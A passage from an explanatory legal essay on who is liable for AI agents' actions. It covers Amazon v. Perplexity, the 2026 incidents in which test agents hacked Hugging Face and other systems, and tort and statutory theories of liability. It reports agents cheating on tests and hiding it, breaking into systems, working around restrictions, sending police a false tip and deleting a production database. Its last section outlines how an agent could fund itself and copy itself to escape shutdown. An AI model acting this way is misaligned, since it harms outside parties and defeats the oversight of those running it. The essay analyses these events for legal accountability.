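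Smith took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that the sergeant had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad reason. It described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Smith relied on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief for his account of Comet, in which only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions. Smith concluded that those activities "by themselves" do not amount to entering Amazon's servers, and that the user enters them with the Assistant's help.

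Amazon had answered that the Assistant works autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so its actions are Perplexity's. It noted that Perplexity itself said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop's website.

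In terms of the safe-deposit box, Smith saw the user as a customer who goes to the bank herself while a friend on the phone, who never enters the bank, tells her which papers to take out. The comparison is weakest on the point Amazon pressed, which is that the user of an AI agent does not perform the actions herself. Smith spent little time on that difference, and a later court is most likely to disagree with him there.

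Smith found support in the rule of lenity. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and its words mean the same thing in a civil suit, so reading it broadly for Amazon would also broaden the crime. He thought that liability here would need a novel interpretation far from the statute's purpose of stopping hacking. He added that if Perplexity were breaking in, its users might be guilty of conspiring with or aiding it, and he doubted that Congress meant to expose them to that liability. Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, had reported a judge's worry at the June hearing about "unintended consequences".

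The users' position also explains why Perplexity did better than Grokster, whose liability rested on its users' infringement. Amazon's customers are entitled to access their own accounts, so if they are the ones doing so, Perplexity probably did not assist any hacking.

Smith's treatment of the California statute is less convincing. The statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. A company whose servers direct the Assistant's clicks seems largely to fit those words. Smith accepted that this definition might be broader than the federal one, but held that the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and that the answer was still the user. He did not explain why a user and a company could not both cause the same click.

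### Two precedents that half fit

Smith acknowledged that *Power Ventures* had implied that Power accessed Facebook's servers. But the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it and focused on authorisation, so he did not treat the point as settled. The engineering also differed, since Power's own computers had connected to Facebook and Power had switched internet addresses to get round a block.

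Perplexity preferred *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court decision about a browser extension that recorded what volunteers saw as they used Facebook normally. Facebook had already sent the data to the volunteers' computers, and the extension never contacted Facebook's servers. That judge also applied lenity and refused to extend the CFAA to cover it. Smith conceded Amazon's objection to the comparison, that the Assistant does more than collect data passively. Comet is built like BrandTotal's extension but behaves more like Power's service, and Smith gave more weight to how it is built.

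Developers can therefore easily change the result, in either direction, by changing an agent's design. An agent could run in a browser on its maker's computers, as OpenAI's Operator did in 2025. Those computers would then contact the shop directly, though a customer who asked for paper towels might notice no difference. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) already tells AI companies that they run less risk under the CFAA if the user's device remains the point of contact. Programmers took a similar lesson from the Ninth Circuit's 2001 *Napster* ruling and quickly acted on it.

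### "Order paper towels"

Amazon made its best argument after it had lost, when it asked on 18 August for a rehearing before eleven of the Ninth Circuit's judges. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon wrote that a user may say only "order paper towels". Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored login and clicks through the secured pages. Amazon argues that Perplexity made all the decisions, because the user never chose to visit Amazon.

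The word "all" goes too far, because the user logged in to Amazon, asked for a purchase and turned on an agent that makes purchases. But the example shows that a user can give only a few words of instruction while the company's models choose the shop, the brand and the delivery date. In the Cablevision case, the customer at least chose which programme to record. The more an agent decides, the less natural it is to say that the user did everything.

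Amazon also argued that the three judges had used the wrong standard to review Chesney's order, and that their ruling might "occupy the field" because there is so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

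### What the judges left open

Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon's loss was of the right kind, or whether Perplexity could be liable for what the Assistant does in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the case continues.

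Smith's most important reservation was that, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself gained entry to Amazon's servers. He gave no test for where that line falls. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), calls the line "undefined and currently invisible" and expects inconsistent rulings and high legal bills.

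On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that the servers do more than the judges understood, it can argue that the August ruling does not cover Perplexity's actual product. There appears to have been no decision on the new complaint by early December.

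### Who should decide whether agents may enter?

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, supported Perplexity because reporters and academics use similar tools. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (Karr, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a service that carries out a user's request "stands in the user's shoes" and, for the purposes of the CFAA, does not act at all. Its best point is that if ignoring a company's letter turns ordinary browsing into hacking, the company can decide what is a federal crime. Meta, for example, threatened legal action against New York University researchers whose volunteers had used a browser extension to share the political advertisements they saw.

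They also cite a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had stalled, changed or ended. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit. The survey is weaker support than it looks, because X can also sue over its terms of service, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule out such claims.

McSherry and colleagues were more concerned with competition. In 2020 Facebook threatened to use hacking law against the makers of a small alternative browser. They argued that a site with that power could also forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use, and a shop could block tools that compare its prices with a rival's. They also argued that most of Amazon's pages are open to anyone, and that the Ninth Circuit had held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from public pages is not access without authorisation. Smith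 did not need to rule on that argument.

Trade associations for retailers, airlines and publishers also filed briefs. After the ruling, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, and said such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. A publisher that relies on advertising earns little when an agent reads its page and reports back to the user. Airlines have sued travel sites for years over unwanted access to their websites. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by inducing another company to access protected parts of Ryanair's website, but the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of loss.

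Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Smith found that only one of the security risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. He also doubted that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame Amazon for a worse shopping experience. Amazon's complaint about disguise is stronger, because a site that cannot recognise agents cannot set rules for them or easily tell a careless one from an attacker. Perplexity could fix this by identifying the Assistant, but Amazon would then block it, even for customers who want its help. A law could require agents to identify themselves and limit the reasons for which a large shop may refuse them, but the CFAA does neither.

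### The no-actor claim turned round

Perplexity won by arguing that its program was not an actor. It told the court that the Assistant "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do", so any intent belonged to the user. This toolmaker claim rests on the opposite premise from the no-actor claim, which blames the program, and a company will find it hard to rely on both. If a Comet user's agent one day makes a ruinous purchase, Perplexity can hardly say that the agent decided on its own. American courts can also refuse to let a party win one case on a position and then take the contrary position in another.

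The argument works only if a user asked for the visit, so it would be little help to the maker of an agent that broke into a website nobody had sent it to.

It also moves responsibility on to the customer. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and Amazon soon did so. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords.

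Contract claims of this kind can succeed where hacking claims fail. After hiQ won its argument about the CFAA, the trial judge found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray notes. hiQ itself had accepted LinkedIn's agreement. If Perplexity has not accepted Amazon's, its users may be the ones in breach, and Amazon would need another claim against Perplexity, such as inducing those users to break their contracts.

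A customer who ignores the terms is unlikely to be guilty of hacking, because *Van Buren* protects people who misuse a system they are allowed to enter. The risk would be greater for someone who kept sending an agent after Amazon had closed their account. Under *Power Ventures*, a site can still withdraw permission, and under Smith's ruling the customer would be the one who had accessed the site. Amazon has much less reason to sue shoppers who want to buy from it than record companies had to sue file sharers, and it can close the shoppers' accounts instead.

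## Who is liable when an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered?

Perplexity avoided an injunction because its customers had asked the Assistant to visit Amazon. In 2026 other AI agents entered computer systems that no customer, employee or executive had asked them to enter. The companies running those agents can argue that no person did the act, which may well work under American hacking law. The argument is much weaker in civil law, where claimants can often win without proving that anyone intended harm.

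### Break-ins during tests

The most serious incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack after turning off some of their usual safeguards. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the test to a Senate subcommittee, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the break-in an offshoot of that effort.

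*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and counted about 17,000 actions in under two days. OpenAI identified its own models as the source some days later. Anthropic then checked the records of its own tests and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a configuration error that had left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access.

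In October Anthropic published a second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police marked it as spam. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library and access to an Australian government health database.

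A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. The database held the live data that the business runs on. PocketOS had put the agent to work itself, so its claims depend largely on its contracts with its suppliers, and software contracts usually limit what a supplier owes. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not chosen to use the agents that affected them, so they would have to rely on the general law.

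### Nobody at the company meant to break in

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same subcommittee that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", as quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). A lawsuit over the incident cites METR's finding that some agents' written reasoning described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would have had good evidence of intent.

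But the words came from a program, and the CFAA requires a person's intent. Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Leonard Bailey, former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not look to a CFAA charge for these incidents under the present statute.

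Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws the broadest conclusion, warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He is probably right about some crimes. The gap is smaller in civil law, because much civil liability rests on carelessness. Ohm himself told senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply.

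One argument for applying the CFAA anyway comes from Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon. He argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its models might do this, and that after a second, third or fourth, the next one is at least "knowing". But Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the relevant part of the CFAA in 1986, to avoid punishing people who stray into other people's files by mistake. A haulage company knows that some of its lorries will crash this year, but it does not intend the crashes.

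Cohen and colleagues rely instead on a clause of the CFAA that applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it disabled a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the internet. That is a fair description of recklessness, but in this clause recklessness concerns only the damage, and a prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access.

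The best precedent for holding OpenAI criminally liable has the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But Morris had written the program to get into computers he had no right to use, so he did intend the access. OpenAI intended its agents to hack only within the test. It may have been terribly careless, but it did not mean for them to break into anything outside the test.

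An executive order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access" a computer. This helps against criminals who send agents to break into systems, but it does not change what prosecutors must prove about a company whose agents broke in without being told to.

### The FTC looks at the company

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson thinks talk of rogue agents makes it too easy for companies to avoid responsibility. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, people do not ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reads this as a warning against using human language about agents to shield the companies that run them. Ferguson also suggested that developers should be liable for harm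 when agents they instruct in hacking tests carry out real hacks, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

His comparison fits an agent that does what it was told better than it fits Hugging Face, where the tool did something it was not told to do. But the comparison does not have to be exact, because the FTC Act bans unfair practices whether or not the company intended harm. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The Commission has used this power for years against companies that protected customers' data badly, without having to show that they intended the breaches.

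Ferguson's position on OpenAI is consistent with his 2024 dissent, when the Commission penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for other people's possible misuse of a general-purpose tool, and the Commission cancelled the order after he became chair. Rytr could argue that it only made the tool, because its users would have been responsible for any deception, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents in its own test.

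On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The Commission plans to demand documents and compel testimony from executives, including some at METR, which had examined incidents for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Milwaukee Sun calls it the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The investigation may produce a clear account of what went wrong, but the FTC's power to punish is limited. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Instead it obtains an order, and the company can be fined if it later breaks it. The Commission would also have to identify injured consumers, which is harder when the direct victim is another technology company.

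### A bakery looks for cheaper flour

A small example makes the civil theories easier to compare. A bakery owner asks an online purchasing service which mill sells the cheapest flour. A software company runs the service, using a model that an AI laboratory built. One mill keeps its trade prices in a private system for existing customers. The service's AI agent finds a password that one of those customers left on a public web page, logs in and reports the price. The mill spends $20,000 investigating and securing its system.

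For AI agents, the laboratory is called the developer, the software company the deployer and the bakery owner the user. The mill has five main theories of liability under American law, and who would be liable depends on the theory.

| Theory | What someone must prove | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | A person intentionally entered the system without permission | Nobody |
| Negligence | Someone took too little care, and this caused the loss | The deployer |
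| Employer-style liability | The agent did wrong while doing the deployer's work | The deployer, if courts accept the comparison |
| Product liability | A defective product injured a person or damaged property | Nobody, because the loss is financial |
| Strict liability for dangerous activity | The activity is unusual and stays very dangerous even with care | Nobody |

The hacking claim fails for the same reason as in the OpenAI case. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity suggests that the person who gives an agent a task may be the one who enters a website, but the bakery owner did not intend to enter the mill's private system. The answer would change if the owner had told the agent to get the mill's private prices somehow. The agent would then be the owner's instrument, and using a program to break in has never been a defence.

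### How much care is enough?

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take it, and a loss that the failure foreseeably caused. Learned Hand, the judge in the case about tugs without radios, offered a formula for the second step in 1947. A precaution is required when

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose that the purchasing service runs 200,000 errands a month and its agent enters a private system once in every 100,000. If each intrusion causes a $20,000 loss, the two expected each month cause $40,000. Suppose also that the service could prevent nine intrusions in ten, for $15,000 a month, by making the agent stop and ask a person before it uses any password the customer did not supply. This would save $36,000, so a service that does without it is careless. Having staff watch every errand might prevent the rest, but if that costs $50,000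 to save the remaining $4,000, the law does not require it.

Even a careful service will therefore let an agent into somebody's private system about once every five months, and the mill harmed this way will have no claim in negligence. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk (Hawthorne). It probably is for a $20,000 loss, since people bear the cost of unavoidable accidents all the time. Negligence looks less adequate if the remaining risk is small but the harm could be enormous.

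A deployer's best defence used to be that the harm was unforeseeable, but the incidents of 2026 have weakened it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) tells the firm's clients that the risk has moved from theoretical misuse to foreseeable legal exposure. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents carries little weight under the CFAA but is strong in negligence, which depends on what a company should have expected. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to weaken a safeguard. Such a record helps a company that weighed the risk sensibly, but it could be used against one that did not, as StreamCast's emails were.

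Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant, so the mill would have to argue that the agent interfered with its property, or rely on one of the exceptions that some states allow. The service could also blame the customer who published the password. The laboratory would be a plausible defendant only if it knew that its model tended to use passwords it found and had neither fixed this nor told the service. The bakery owner asked for the price of flour and did nothing careless.

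### Is the agent like an employee?

Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable after a driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus, although the company had told its drivers not to. If a human buyer at the purchasing service had used the stray password, the mill could make the service pay by proving only that the buyer committed a wrong while doing the service's work. The bakery would probably owe nothing, because customers are not usually liable for an independent contractor's wrongs.

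Employer liability is the mill's most attractive theory. It makes the service liable even for intrusions that reasonable care would not have prevented, and because the buyer's act was deliberate, the rule about financial losses would usually not apply. But an AI agent is not a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Employer liability also requires the worker to have committed a wrong, and many wrongs require a state of mind.

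Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose a way round this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that AI programs have no intentions and argue that the law should judge them by objective standards, as it often judges people. A driver who honestly believes they are driving well is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down. A court could likewise ask what a reasonable human buyer would have done with the password, and hold the company that used the program to that standard. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This principle is hard to dispute, because the purchasing service would otherwise avoid the legal risk of using a human agent as well as saving the salary.

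The proposal works best for civil wrongs. Extending it to the CFAA would mean convicting a person without a guilty mind because a program behaved as if it had one, and the rule of lenity weighs against that. Legislatures can, however, describe an agent's conduct without attributing a mind to it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that California's and New York's new statutes on advanced AI models refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

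Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more doubtful about how far agency law can extend to AI agents. He describes a start-up founder who puts three AI agents to work without supervision, one of which scrapes websites for market research. Lawyers could ask whether that agent respected the websites' terms, as they would about an employee, but Kolt thinks it would be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable for what autonomous agents do. He calls the agents "de facto" subjects of law, because they can obey or break legal rules even though no court can hold them to account.

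His earlier paper, *Governing AI Agents*, explains the limits of the comparison. Employers control employees through incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment. These may not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. An employee who breaks into a mill's computer knows they risk dismissal and prison. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose, so the law has to deter the company instead. That is a reason to make the company's liability stricter than an ordinary employer's, though the company also has fewer ways to prevent the harm.

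### Is the agent a defective product?

American product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker or seller of a defective product even if they had no contract with each other. The defect can be a flaw in one item, a dangerous design or a missing warning. Claims about software would usually concern its design, and the claimant generally has to show that a safer design was practical. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as one in a suit over a teenager's suicide.

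The laboratory and the purchasing service could both be sellers in this sense, and the bakery owner could not. But product liability covers injuries to people and damage to property, and judges usually leave purely financial losses, such as the mill's $20,000 bill, to contract law. The theory would work much better for someone hurt by an agent that controls a machine.

The European Union has settled some of these questions. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether the software runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

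Several rules help claimants who cannot examine how a system works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was software, or a software update, that it still controlled. When a company builds another firm's defective model into its own service, the claimant can sue either firm or both for the full amount.

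These rules are generous, but they cover a fairly small group of people. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for those purposes. A family whose household agent deleted its photographs could claim, but a German mill or a European company in PocketOS's position could not. The Directive would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either, because a company that tests a research model internally has not placed it on the market. The European Commission proposed a companion law to help people bring fault-based claims about AI, which would have covered more of these cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

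### Dynamite and dogs

Some activities are so dangerous that the person who carries them out must pay for the harm, however careful they were. The standard example is blasting with dynamite. American courts mainly ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a serious risk of physical harm that reasonable care cannot remove. Comparing flour prices is not very dangerous, and AI purchasing agents are becoming common, so the mill would lose this claim.

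Running thousands of hacking agents with their safeguards off is a much better candidate for strict liability. Few organisations do it, and the incidents suggest that even careful companies have not contained the risk. The developer would be liable because it runs the agents. The case is weakest on physical harm, since the Hugging Face agents broke into computers but injured nobody. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, a rule that would probably not cover the incident that led to the hearing.

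Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center draw on animal law to answer this question. As Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they would classify AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether someone can be held accountable for them. They compare a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian, whose owner puts right the occasional mistake, and a system that ranks emergency room patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner who pays for the harm it does.

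The common law's one-bite rule fits the incidents of 2026 particularly well. Under it, the owner of an ordinary dog was strictly liable for a bite only if they already knew that this dog was dangerous. Kajunju's argument is a newer form of the same rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had the equivalent of a first bite, but it is unclear whether knowledge about one model carries over to its successor, which the company has trained differently and tested again. A developer will argue that the successor is a different model, but a court might reasonably answer that the two are closely enough related for the knowledge to carry over.

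### What AB 316 takes away

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers developers, deployers and users.

The statute removes one defence and creates no new liability. A defendant can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. If the mill sued in California, the purchasing service could not argue that its agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the customer who published the password should pay part of the damages.

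Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, which is close to the forbidden argument that the model acted on its own. The better reading is probably that the defendant must rely on its own conduct and knowledge. It can explain what it tested and what the tests showed, but it cannot use the agent's independence as a defense in itself. AB 316 would have added little to Moffatt's case against Air Canada, where the tribunal rejected a similar argument without a statute.

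### Nonprofits sue

A lawsuit against OpenAI may be the first test of AB 316. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed it in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC reported that it appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

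LASST relies on the California hacking statute that Amazon also used against Perplexity. The statute is easier to satisfy than the CFAA because it requires only knowledge rather than intention, and because its phrase "causes to be accessed" is a fairly good description of what a company does when it runs agents. The Ninth Circuit read that phrase narrowly in Perplexity's favour by attributing the access to a user, but no user sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

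LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew. AB 316 does not help much, because a company that says it did not know is denying part of the claim, not blaming the AI. The complaint's strongest allegation is that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, days before the break-in. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the broader allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. If true, that is very good evidence of negligence and comes closer to showing knowledge than anything in the CFAA debate, though knowing that agents have misbehaved inside a test is different from knowing that they are entering another company's computers.

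LASST also has to show that it can bring the case. California's hacking statute gives the owner of the damaged computer a right to sue, but Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people enforce other statutes if they have lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives LASST's argument some support. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face was doing nothing. Unlike in the Uniswap case, the defendant is easy to find, but the injured company has not sued.

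The Unfair Competition Law does not allow damages, so LASST wants a court order. Part of the order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. That wording would add little to the existing statute, and it might not cover another incident if nobody at OpenAI knew about it until afterwards. An order requiring specific safeguards during tests would be more useful, but harder for a judge to write and supervise.

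A second suit, filed on 12 November under the same law, asks for much more. Four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Whitmer is one of their lawyers. In their complaint, the nonprofits quote the companies' own leaders on the danger and argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

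This evidence makes continuing to build the systems look unreasonable, but the more firmly the nonprofits prove that nobody controls the agents, the harder it becomes to argue that the companies knowingly committed the break-ins. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry under a general statute about business practices. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had made a narrower request on 28 September, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. No court appears to have ruled on any of these requests by early December.

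### Two bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Ferguson also wants to try existing law first. But if Weil is right about the gaps in existing law, creators are not liable for everything their agents do, and Bessent's policy would need new legislation to work.

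Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the September hearing, wants that legislation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that this puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. His principle is "if you break it, you pay for it", but the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he has proposed with Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, is more cautious. Stanciuc reports that the bill would make developers liable for not reasonably restricting their models' ability to hack. This is close to negligence, but victims could rely on a clear duty owed by the developer, whereas under the general law they have to argue that one exists.

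Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has released a draft that would impose strict liability, making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Trahan's draft comes closer to Hawley's slogan than his own bill does. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

In the purchasing service example, a reasonableness rule like the one in the Hawley–Murphy bill would make the laboratory pay if it had done too little to limit what its model could break into. Under strict liability like Trahan's, it could also owe the $4,000 a month of losses that no sensible precaution would prevent. Unlike a company that has already met a reasonableness standard, it would then have a reason to look for cheaper precautions. But the software company runs the service and decides whether the agent must ask before using a password. If the laboratory always pays, the software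 company has less reason to add that step. Laboratories would probably respond by requiring their customers to install such controls and to share the cost of any claims.

Strict liability also cannot make a company pay more than it has. The November complaint cites Anthropic's share prospectus, which warns that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company bankrupted by a loss that size would pay no more for a catastrophe ten times worse. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that did not happen. Under that approach, a court that held OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face break-in could award more than the cost of the clean-up.

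## What if an AI agent has no owner a court can reach?

The Hawley–Murphy bill and Trahan's draft both assume that a court can find the company behind an agent. Finding the company was easy with OpenAI and Anthropic, but an agent that pays its own bills might have nobody behind it, or nobody a victim could identify. Such an agent would be the clearest case for the claim that there is no defendant to sue.

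### How an agent could pay its own way

An ordinary agent stops when its operator cancels the account that pays for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could end that dependence in stages.

An AI agent with no owner a court can reach would first need money it could spend without a bank. Software can hold a crypto wallet's private key as easily as a person can, and the operator can give up access to the key. Hu and Fangting (2026) explain in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that a sealed part of a computer chip can generate a key that nobody can extract, not even the person who started the agent.

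The agent would then have to earn at least as much as it spends:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. They also cite a LinkedIn post whose author said an AI agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. An agent with that income would have only about $32 a week left after paying for the model, and the post is weak evidence that the income would last.

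To survive the loss of its server, the agent would also have to copy itself faster than anyone could shut the copies down. It could rent computers from services that accept cryptocurrency, and it would trade through smart contracts. Hu and Fangting point out that such an agent does not die when it goes bankrupt. It freezes when its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction, and it starts again if anybody sends it money, even decades later.

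### How much of this exists in 2026

Parts of this scenario already exist. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, hosts agents that hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their computing and create successor agents. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social media account and a crypto wallet. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects have one source of income, usually the sale of joke tokens called meme coins, so a change in a platform's rules could ruin them. Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, is publicly known, so a court could find him.

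An "unstoppable" program may still need its operator. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes another agent, on the Solana blockchain, whose on-chain rules nobody has been able to change since 2 August 2026. But at every step, the operator's computer has to produce a mathematical proof, and the operator has to sign a reading of the agent's environment and pay the transaction fee. A judge could therefore stop the agent by ordering the operator to switch off that computer.

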